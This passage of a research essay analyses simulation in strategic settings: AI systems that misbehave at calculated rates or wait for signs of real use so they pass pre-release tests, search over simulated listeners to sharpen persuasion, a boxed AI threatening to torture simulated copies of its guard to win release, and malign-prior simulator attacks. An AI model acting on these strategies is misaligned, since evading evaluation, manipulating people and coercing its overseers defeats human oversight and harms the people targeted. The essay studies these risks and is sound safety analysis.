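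Intelligence still helps an agent simulate another with less computation, choose a good reply, or predict a target whose code is unavailable, but it can't replace the access needed to run an exact copy.

Sometimes the target willingly gives access. Bobble shares its code because it expects to earn $25,000 if Alice can check the AI and nothing if she can't. The owner of the password would refuse. Alice must also be sure that the code she simulates is the code that will manage her money, since Bobble could give her a fake or change the program afterwards.

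### A test as a simulation of use

A developer who tests an AI system before releasing it is also simulating a target before deciding whether to trust it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a very small example. An AI agent that manages someone's money gets 1 for investing it and 3 for stealing it. The owner first runs the agent once in a simulation, and if it steals there, it gets nothing. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to steal with the same probability x in both. It expects

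(1 − x)(1 + 2x)

which is highest at x = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. Without the test, the agent would always steal. With a second test, the first factor becomes (1 − x)², and the agent does best by never stealing. If it could recognise the simulation, however, it would invest there, steal in reality and get the full 3.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it passes them all. Before testing, the developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be well-intentioned or misaligned. A misaligned assistant prefers to write insecure code once released.

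If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on a fixed 1% of inputs, it would almost never pass 1,000 tests. After a clean result, the chance that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate of misbehaviour with the tests in mind. Suppose that it can't tell tests from real use, and that an honest use is worth no more to it than not being released. It then chooses the probability p of misbehaving that maximises

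(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

which is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the expected number of times it misbehaves in use. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in the 10,000 uses. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often but still have a 37% chance of passing. In this example, extra tests reduce the harm a misaligned system does without making the developer more likely to catch it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call reducing the harm "disciplining" the system and catching it "screening" it out.

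Which effect is stronger depends heavily on how much the system values honest use. The figures below come from the same model, on a scale where the system values each misbehaviour in use at 1 and not being released at 0.

| Value of an honest use | Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Misbehaviours in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
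| −0.01 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

A system that gains even slightly from honest work has too much to lose by misbehaving. If it loses slightly from honest work, it has to misbehave fairly often to make release worthwhile, so the tests almost always catch it. The 37% figure applies only when the system neither gains nor loses from honest work, which is unlikely in a real system, and a developer usually won't know which row applies.

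### When the system can recognise real use

A strategic system that can always recognise real use behaves well in every test and misbehaves after release, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions when their software detected a test. More tests of the same kind therefore reveal nothing further about the system's intentions.

A system that only occasionally recognizes real use can still get past testing. Kovařík and colleagues describe a model from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) in which some inputs contain a clue that proves whether they are tests or real uses. If real uses contain such clues often enough, the system can behave well until it sees one that proves the use is real. In the coding example, if honest use is worth nothing to the system, this becomes its best strategy once about one in 1,000 real uses is unmistakable. It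 then passes every test and misbehaves about ten times after release, however many more tests are run.

Clues in the tests, by contrast, reduce the number of tests that can catch the system misbehaving, because it behaves well whenever it recognises one. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests, it can misbehave on about 1% of the other inputs and still have a 37% chance of passing. The developer gets about as much protection as from 100 convincing tests. The models in the realism experiments described earlier recognised most simulated tests, which suggests that this loss could be large. But those experiments did not measure how often a model can be certain that a use is real, which the strategy of waiting depends on.

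An evaluator may therefore gain more from removing signs that appear only in real use than from adding tests. One way is to restrict what the system sees after release so that it matches what the system saw in tests. The system must also not remember its tests, or it could work out that testing is over. Chen and colleagues prove that if the evaluator can't commit to a testing rule in advance, testing helps only when the system is unsure whether its task is real. An evaluator that can commit can screen or discipline the system as thoroughly as it likes by running more tests.

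A strategic system can also exploit tests that cover only some kinds of task. Tewolde and colleagues extend the game to several scenarios, such as writing code and giving emotional support. A system may behave perfectly in one scenario so that it can misbehave in another after release. Finding the system's best strategy is computationally hard in general, but in a testing problem whose decision tree had about 4 million nodes, one of their algorithms took seven minutes to find a strategy that no small change would improve.

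All these calculations assume that the evaluator recognises misbehaviour. If some harmful code looks like an honest mistake or goes unnoticed, a misaligned system can write that kind of code in every test and still pass. Kovařík and colleagues warn against trusting conclusions that hold only in a simple model, such as the idea that enough tests can make harm arbitrarily small. That idea fails if the system can do harm that the tests don't detect, or can sometimes be certain that it is in real use.

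## Using simulated listeners to persuade real people

The seller who tried two prices on a model of the buyer could also have a language model write many versions of a message, then send the one that a simulated listener scores highest. A charity could use this method to choose a fundraising letter, or a fraudster to choose a fake invoice. Either could reject thousands of drafts without any real person seeing them.

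### What the persuader gains by choosing

Suppose the real effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so s measures how much better some drafts work than others. The simulated scores correlate with the real effects at r. If a draft's score is z standard deviations above the average, its real effect is on average r × s × z better than the average draft's. The best of N scores is typically E(N) standard deviations above the average, where E(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with sending a random draft, the persuader therefore gains about

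r × s × E(N)

Researchers often measure persuasion in points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. The table gives the gain in points when s is 1.

| Drafts scored | E(N) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 4.13 |

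Going from 1,000 drafts to 10,000 takes ten times as much simulation and increases the gain by only 19%. Doubling r doubles the gain. Without a better simulator, a persuader would need more than ten billion drafts to get twice the gain that 1,000 drafts give. Ten drafts and a simulator with r = 0.85 produce a larger gain than a million drafts and a simulator with r = 0.2.

The persuader could also test every draft on real people. If people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, testing each draft on 26 people gives scores that correlate with the real effects at 0.2. Raising the correlation to 0.85 takes about 1,600 people per draft, or 1.6 million for 1,000 drafts. Few persuaders could afford to recruit that many people, so an accurate simulator would give them accurate scores they couldn't easily get otherwise.

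The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, but drafts from one language model tend to resemble each other. If 1,000 drafts have only as much variety as 50 independent ones, E(N) falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The formula also assumes that r is as high among the top-scoring drafts as among the rest, which may well be false. Both r and s must apply to the audience and outcome the persuader cares about. A simulator that predicts which advert people say they like may not predict which one makes them buy. However, if the simulator exaggerates every effect by the same factor, the choice of draft is unaffected because the ranking stays the same.

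### How well simulated effects match real ones

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments and compared its answers across the experimental conditions. The simulated effects correlated with the 476 real ones at 0.85. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data.

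A persuader choosing between drafts on one topic should probably expect a lower r, because the 0.85 covers many different experiments and some topics are easier to move people on than others. A simulator could get a fairly high correlation by predicting which topics those are, even if it couldn't predict which of two messages on the same topic would work better. The paper also reports results for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that typically compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome. Correlations there were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

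Simulators are worse at predicting the size of an effect. In a commentary on the study, Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found in *Can AI Debias the News?* that language models also overestimated how well their own rewrites of liberal headlines would work on conservative readers. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no effect on those readers, but more thorough reframing did. A persuader using such a simulator might choose the right message but greatly overestimate its effect.

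Simulating a group is more complicated because its members influence each other. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy experiments in which people decided as a group of equals or advised a leader. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results were published in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may also have included reports of them.

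Headlines are a closer test of choosing between drafts. The news site Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* uses 2,892 pairs of these headlines with clearly different click rates. The last column below converts each success rate into the r that would produce it on random pairs with normally distributed effects, using success rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

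| Simulated reader | Picked the headline with more clicks | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% | 0.12 |
| Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on earlier clicks | 83.2% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% | 0.91 |

The implied values are too high for ordinary drafts, because clearly different headlines are easier to rank. Given all the headlines for an article, usually about four, the trained 8B model picked the best one 46% of the time. Even so, records of what an audience did helped more than a larger model did, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the click records did better than Opus 5.5 without them.

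Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and found that this meaningfully improved predictions for studies the models had not seen. But some behaviour remains hard to predict from text. In the headline paper's test on how long people watch short videos, a trained model was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

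### How much messages differ

The evidence on s is thinner, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough figure. It reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion so far, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models given only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The next best of the eight strategies beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, and some, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than it. Strategies therefore seem to differ by a point or two, and drafts that follow the same strategy may differ by less.

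People in these experiments were paid to have a conversation and gave their opinions straight after it, so effects in an actual campaign are likely to be smaller. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much smaller, using the example of a video about immigration that had moved survey participants by 16 points. The campaign would show the video as a YouTube advert and follow up a day later. If a tenth of every message's effect survived, s would also fall to a tenth, and so would the persuader's gain from choosing between messages.

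For other outcomes, wording can matter a lot. In one Upworthy test, 1.20% of people who saw a headline stating that a superhero had a mental illness clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for a headline that put the same story as a question. Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen model both picked the question headline.

### Messages that a simulator chose, tested on people

The formula predicts a gain, but only a test on people can show whether messages chosen by a simulator work better. Meta has tried this with adverts. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took past Facebook adverts that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to score the text, with higher scores for the versions that people had clicked more. They then trained a language model to write adverts that the reward model scored highly.

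For ten weeks, about 35,000 advertisers got suggestions either from this writer or from one trained only to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with the new writer had click-through rates that were 6.7% higher in relative terms, so a rate of 1% would become 1.07%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that do best, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose between.

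Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. In live conversations, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model was a crude simulated listener because it predicted only a change in belief.

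Choosing replies this way raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Models that leading companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models gave more consistent replies (a smaller s in the formula), leaving less to choose between.

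The expected maximum of 12 draws is 1.63, so if each conversation counts as a single choice, the two gains imply that r × s was about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the others. The product for a single reply was probably much lower, because the software made a new choice at each of about seven turns per conversation. If r stayed the same, choosing from 1,000 replies each time would take more than 80 times as much computation and roughly double the gains, to 4.6 and 1.3 points.

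### Simulated listeners that give in too easily

A reward model predicts the effect of one reply at a time. To rehearse a whole conversation, the persuader needs a simulated listener that replies and changes its mind as a person would. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their beliefs after every message from an AI persuader. People fell into two groups of about equal size. One group's beliefs hardly changed, while the other's shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back.

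The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was the same, but its prompt also described how the relevant beliefs depend on each other. For example, someone who thinks short videos shorten attention spans is more likely to agree that social media makes people stupid. The third kept these beliefs in an explicit network of probabilities. For each message, a language model split the text into separate claims, a fixed rule adjusted the probabilities, and a language model wrote a reply that fitted the new beliefs.

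| Listener | Rated human-likeness, 0 to 100 | Error in predicting real people's beliefs | Extra movement from bare repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.143 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | 0.145 | +0.076 |
| Language model with the beliefs described | 64.2 | 0.145 | +0.098 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 | Not tested |

GPT-5.4, a language model, rated 50 conversations of each type. Its ratings show that the belief network's conversations looked human to a model, which is weaker evidence than matching what people do. On the measure that used real people's beliefs, the three listeners performed almost equally well, and all did slightly better than a prediction based on another person with similar starting beliefs. That comparison covered only one topic and 76 participants, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

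The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to rehearse on an ordinary language model. It shows what happened when the persuader just repeated at every turn that the statement was true, or that it was false. This moved both language-model listeners more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 shifted the ordinary listener's belief by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition shifted it by 0.89. The study did not test repetition on people, but it seems very unlikely to beat real arguments there.

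The choice of simulated listener can greatly change how persuasion strategies rank. When Moore and colleagues compared six persuaders, bare repetition came first with one language-model listener and second with the other, ahead of most leading models, but last with the belief network.

### How a search exploits the simulator's mistakes

A draft can get a high score because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the highest-scoring of many drafts is usually both good and overrated. If the simulator's errors add to the real effects and are independent of them, a fraction r² of the top draft's apparent advantage is real. When r is 0.2 and s is 1 point, the top draft of 1,000 appears to be 16 points better than average but is really 0.65 points better. When r is 0.85, it appears to be 3.8 points better and is really 2.8 points better.

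The persuader still gains something in both cases. However, it can do worse than choosing a draft at random if the simulator has a rare but large blind spot. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a phrase that always persuades the simulated listener but irritates real people and lowers the real effect by 1 point. Otherwise, r is 0.5 and s is 1 point.

| Drafts scored | Chance that a draft with the phrase wins | Average real gain |
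|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 63% | −0.1 points |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | −0.2 points |

Searching 1,000 drafts would gain 1.6 points if there were no blind spot. Because of the blind spot, searching more drafts makes the result worse, since the search is more likely to find the phrase. Correlations measured on ordinary messages would hardly reveal the problem, because 99% of messages don't contain the phrase.

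Researchers have found several milder quirks of this kind. Real readers clicked less on headlines with question marks, but the untrained Qwen model preferred them. Opus 5.5 got the direction right but underestimated the effect by more than half. According to *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models asked which of two messages is more persuasive tend to choose the second. A persuader who notices this bias can cancel it out by asking in both orders. The choice of question also matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people's ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate how much it persuades them, and a simulated listener could reproduce that mistake perfectly.

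Training a writer against a simulated listener makes the writer more likely to exploit it, because training shifts the writer towards whatever scores well. Jiang and colleagues found that their advert writer tended to write too much, so they added a penalty for length. They also penalised it for drifting far from its original style, which kept its output closer to the kind of adverts the reward model had learned from. A simpler safeguard is to use the simulator only to make a shortlist, then test that on real people. Testing twenty drafts on 1,600 people each would take 32,000 people instead of 1.6 million. Facebook or a large political campaign could run a test that large, but someone writing to a single official couldn't.

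### Whether the persuader needs to simulate the individual

Everything so far concerns the average effect on a group. A persuader that knows its targets might choose a different message for each person. That requires predicting how each person's response differs from other people's, and the studies of digital twins found that language models do this poorly.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much personalisation increases persuasion. They told some models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. For a third group, a reward model used all this information to choose replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points without any information about the listener. Two versions of GPT-4o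 that the researchers treated as equal in scale differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

Results are much more favourable in simulated tests. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to influence simulated clients in debates, counselling and everyday requests. In the debates, showing the models each client's profile raised their persuasion scores by 18% on average. In the experiments with people, a gain of 0.43 points would be about 5% of the effect of a basic instruction. The outcomes differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but simulated clients can be expected to exaggerate the benefit. The profile determines how a simulated client behaves, so a persuader who reads it knows almost everything that matters about the client, which no profile could provide for a real person. Han and colleagues also compared simulated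 clients with the five people they imitated, and the persuader's scores with the two groups correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50.

Knowing the individual helps more with predicting what will interest them. In the headline paper's test on news, a model's predictions of which article a reader would click were right 29% of the time without the reader's history and 38% with it. A persuader could use such a history to decide which subject to raise with someone, even if the best argument on that subject is much the same for everyone.

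A chatbot can also learn what it needs during the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), about 2,000 people chose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, 27% with a chatbot that only placed them first, and 61% with a chatbot that placed them first and was also told to promote them. Most of the increase over the search engine therefore came from what the chatbots wrote, and they wrote it without rehearsing on a separate simulated listener.

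Only 22% of people whose chatbot promoted sponsored books reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide what they were doing, that fell to 15%, but the share choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 41%. The choice of book was fairly easy to influence compared with people's politics, since a reader who wants a thriller may not care much which one.

### Outarguing experts

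*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The result suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mainly on understanding the listener, because if it did, the debaters' years of practice should have given them an advantage over the AI.

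Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The tool was somewhat like the persuader's simulator, but it simulated the rival rather than the listener. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

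The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. The unrestricted AI had written about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It still knew just as much about the listener, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. But shorter replies also leave less room for tailoring, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of supplying more information.

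The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and choosing replies with the reward model increased the number of claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A persuader who optimises against a simulated listener may therefore produce longer, less accurate messages with more factual claims, without learning anything about the listener's particular weaknesses.

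### Persuading many people at once

A persuader who sends everyone the same message pays only once to search for the best draft. Suppose it scores 1,000 drafts on 1,000 simulated listeners, using 500 tokens per score. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $5,000, or half a cent per person for an audience of a million. Scoring 1,000 drafts on a simulation of each person instead would cost $5 per person, or $5 million. For most voters, the small gain from personalisation would not justify spending $5 each. But if the target is a finance officer who can approve a large payment, even a slightly better chance of success could be worth thousands of dollars.

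Small average gains can matter when the audience is large. If each point gained changed the decisions of 1% of people, a gain of 0.65 points would change 6,500 decisions in a million, and a gain of 2.8 points would change 28,000. Points on an agreement scale don't convert that directly into votes or purchases, and a rival campaign can run the same search. But AI persuasion can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In the last of the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

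Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones by how much harm they would do. A safeguard would have to recognise the ranking itself as misuse, which is difficult because health agencies have good reasons to request the same ranking.

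### Long relationships

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations of around ten minutes, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot for months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. If a monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change remained after each month, the change would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. More frequent conversations would produce a larger total change, unless people tired of the arguments. Nobody has measured this accumulation, and the effect of a tenth conversation could easily be much smaller than that of the first.

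A persuader can also learn directly from its target over a long relationship. Suppose a person's response to a single message varies by about 10 points for reasons the persuader can't see. To tell apart two styles of argument, the persuader would need roughly eight tries of each if their effects differ by 10 points, and about 800 of each if they differ by 1 point. So it could discover fairly quickly any large differences between people, such as whether someone belongs to the half who hardly move, but it would rarely learn which of two good arguments suits someone slightly better.

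Testing appeals on the real person gives the persuader data that no survey or profile contains, and it doesn't depend on a simulator being right. But the person may notice a clumsy attempt and remember it. A simulated listener would be most useful for appeals that the persuader could try only once, such as a request for money or an attempt to turn the person against a friend. It would also have the least data on how the person responds to those appeals.

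## Influencing an agent by running copies of it

A persuader who rehearses on a simulated listener uses the simulation only to choose what to say. Simulation could also influence a target directly, because a target that can't rule out being one of the simulated copies has reason to care how the simulator treats them.

### A threat against copies of the guard

In Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), an AI confined to a sealed computer asks its guard, Dave, to release it. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him, each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. It will then torture every copy that also refuses, for a thousand subjective years. The AI asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

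Suppose there are N copies and one original, and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them. The copies are in the same state as he is, so they decide as he does. Let H be the harm to a tortured copy and L the loss if the original releases the AI. His expected losses are

refusing: NH / (N + 1)

yielding: L / (N + 1)

so yielding looks better when NH is greater than L. The table assumes that releasing the AI is 10 million times as bad as the torture of one copy, and gives the losses in units of H.

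| Copies | Chance that Dave is the original | Loss from refusing | Loss from yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 5 million | Refuse |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.1 | Yield |

With a million copies, Dave should be almost certain that he is a copy, but he should still refuse, because his answer matters so much if he is the original. He is much easier to coerce if he cares only about himself, because L is then just his own share of the damage. That share may be smaller than H, in which case a single copy is enough. A guard who cares about his copies as much as himself faces the same inequality even if he knows he is the original.

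### Weak points in the threat

The philosopher Adam Elga defends equal weighting with the case of Dr Evil, who learns that someone has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil ought to surrender. Giving each copy less weight protects Dave only a little. If he considers himself a thousand times less likely to be any given copy than to be the original, the AI needs a thousand times as many copies. Adding copies stops working only if Dave caps his total credence in being a copy. If the cap is 1%, yielding can look better only if H is more than 99 times L.

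The copies must be unable to tell that they are copies, but unlike a persuader's simulated listener, they don't have to predict what Dave will say. An AI that knows Dave only through a text terminal could hardly reproduce his memories. It could invent guards with plausible memories of their own, and Dave might reply that none of them would remember his bookshelf. But each invented guard could say the same about its own bookshelf, so it is unclear how much this reassures him.

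Carrying out the threat would also take a lot of computing. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for a spiking network, running a million copies for five minutes takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 35 days at peak speed. Torturing all the copies for a thousand simulated years would take the same cluster about 10 million years. The AI can't save computing by running the five minutes once and branching afterwards, because only one copy would then exist at the moment of decision.

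Once Dave has refused, torturing the copies gains the AI nothing, and he can switch off its computer. The AI could run the copies before making the threat, but it would use the computing power without knowing whether the threat will work. In either case, Dave can't check whether the copies exist.

Dave could also adopt a policy of switching off any AI that threatens to torture copies of him. An AI that can copy him accurately will foresee this and have no reason to make the threat, so accurate copying works in his favour. But the AI might first commit itself to carrying out its threats whatever its targets do, and if neither side gives way, both lose. Dave also has to distinguish threats from offers. If the AI were already torturing copies because it enjoyed it, offering to stop in return for something would be an ordinary trade.

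Another defence is for Dave to resolve that, if humanity ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will ask it to run far more copies of him as he is at this moment and reward those that refused. If he believes he would keep this resolution, he is more likely to be a copy awaiting a reward than one facing torture.

### Changing an AI's most probable environment

Yudkowsky imagines a distant superintelligence that influences an AI on Earth without talking to it. The superintelligence runs so many copies of the AI that the AI concludes it is probably one of them. Because the superintelligence controls the copies' surroundings, it can choose what the AI's most probable environment is like.

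This matters for AIs whose goals refer to the causes of what they sense. For example, developers might build an AI to work out who is typing its instructions and do what those people really want. If the AI decides that a distant simulator is producing the keystrokes, it may start doing what the simulator wants instead.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about the physical causes of its experiences, including the possibility that it is running inside someone else's computer. Such beliefs must be able to corrupt its goals. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a logical decision theory, which means choosing as though their choice also determines what others correctly predict about them. The last condition is necessary because the AI and these superintelligences never communicate, and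 the damage comes from the AI's own model of what they would do.

He mainly advises keeping any AI that isn't fully autonomous from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. He also recommends caution about designs in which a mistaken belief about the environment alone could cause a catastrophe. A safer design would include a check that depends on a direct signal to the AI, such as a switch its programmers can press, and alarms that go off if it begins to imagine distant agents manipulating it.

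A commenter on his article thinks it is futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, and expects a competent learner to correct itself. If an AI has acted a hundred times on the belief that it is in a simulation and been wrong each time, it should stop believing it. One reply is that the belief might be true of most such AIs. A superintelligence would need extremely few resources to run an AI from before an intelligence explosion, so it might really run millions of copies. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail.

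The simulations need little computing compared with what the boxed AI would need. If an important decision takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, as in the earlier example, simulating that decision a million times takes a little over three minutes on the cluster of H100s at peak speed. The simulator can invent the AI's memories and stop each copy once it has decided.

Finding the target is harder, because the distant agent has never seen our AI and doesn't have its weights. The agent can instead run many similar AIs, as long as ours can't tell by introspection that it isn't one of them. Running a million copies of each of a billion designs would take a billion times as much computing as running a million copies of one design, but this might still be small compared with what the agent stands to gain.

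### Simulators inside the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that simulators might also influence an idealised method of prediction that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This assigns a probability to every sequence of data x by adding up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program in bits)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs carry most of the weight. The method predicts the next bit by comparing the probabilities of the two ways the sequence could continue. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight in the prior, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have more weight than a longer one that finishes in a second.

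In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu explains how this could give simulators influence. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might discover that their physics is a short program and realise that their actions affect the predictions of anyone using the universal prior. They could then simulate the user's world and make part of their own universe output exactly what the user observes. When the user faces an important decision, the simulators could change the output to mislead the user.

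An honest program must describe the user's universe and specify which camera or keyboard in it produces the data. The simulators have an advantage because they can ignore most places and aim only at important decisions made with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that about one universe in a million to one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses would give the simulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits in program length. He also guesses that a universe that produces such simulators can be described in 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with the roughly one million bytes of observations available to the user.

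The number of copies matters less here than in the other arguments, since a single simulation can have a large weight if its output is easy to locate. But the simulation must be very accurate, because a program counts only while its output matches everything the user has observed. The prior does not penalise the long running time this requires, but the simulators have to use resources that they could use for something else. In a discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a civilisation that spends a billion billion years of effort studying its possible targets and still uses only a tiny fraction of its resources.

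Running simulations might be pointless if many civilisations push a prediction in different directions, because their influence could cancel out. Xu replies that the civilisation with the shortest description may dominate, since weight falls exponentially with description length. Even 100 equally matched civilisations could agree to each act with a probability of 1%, so that each would have all the influence a hundredth of the time. But coordinating this without contact may be difficult.

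The simulators also don't know which part of their universe the program reads as output. One critic in the discussion with Christiano gives an example with 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible output rules, and the simulators can't identify the right one, however intelligent they are, if nothing they observe distinguishes the rules. Christiano answers that they can try many outputs at once, such as giant structures and record-breaking physics experiments. He adds that the honest program has a similar problem, because a rule that reads one ordinary camera on Earth would be very complicated.

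*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the simulators can study only people who use approximations. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to predict one camera is extremely slow. If the approximation includes the simulators' own universe, their simulation has to contain a slower copy of itself, so it can't catch up with the present. A commenter replies that the simulators may not need a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without building a copy of the government.

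*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions the simulators must meet. They must evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have vast computing power and care a great deal about other universes. In an example the post quotes from Wei Dai, the simulators build a trillion physical replicas of the user's planet, with hidden machines that intervene at crucial moments. They can stop each replica after the intervention and reuse its resources for another. But a user who passes many such moments without intervention should gradually learn not to expect one. The post concludes that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

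Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. He imagines humanity asking a superintelligent predictor, the Oracle, whether the president will in ten years approve of a decision to go to war with aliens. The Oracle thinks that simulators may have run millions of copies of it at this moment, and that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show the president approving only if humanity gives in, so it predicts that surrender will turn out better.

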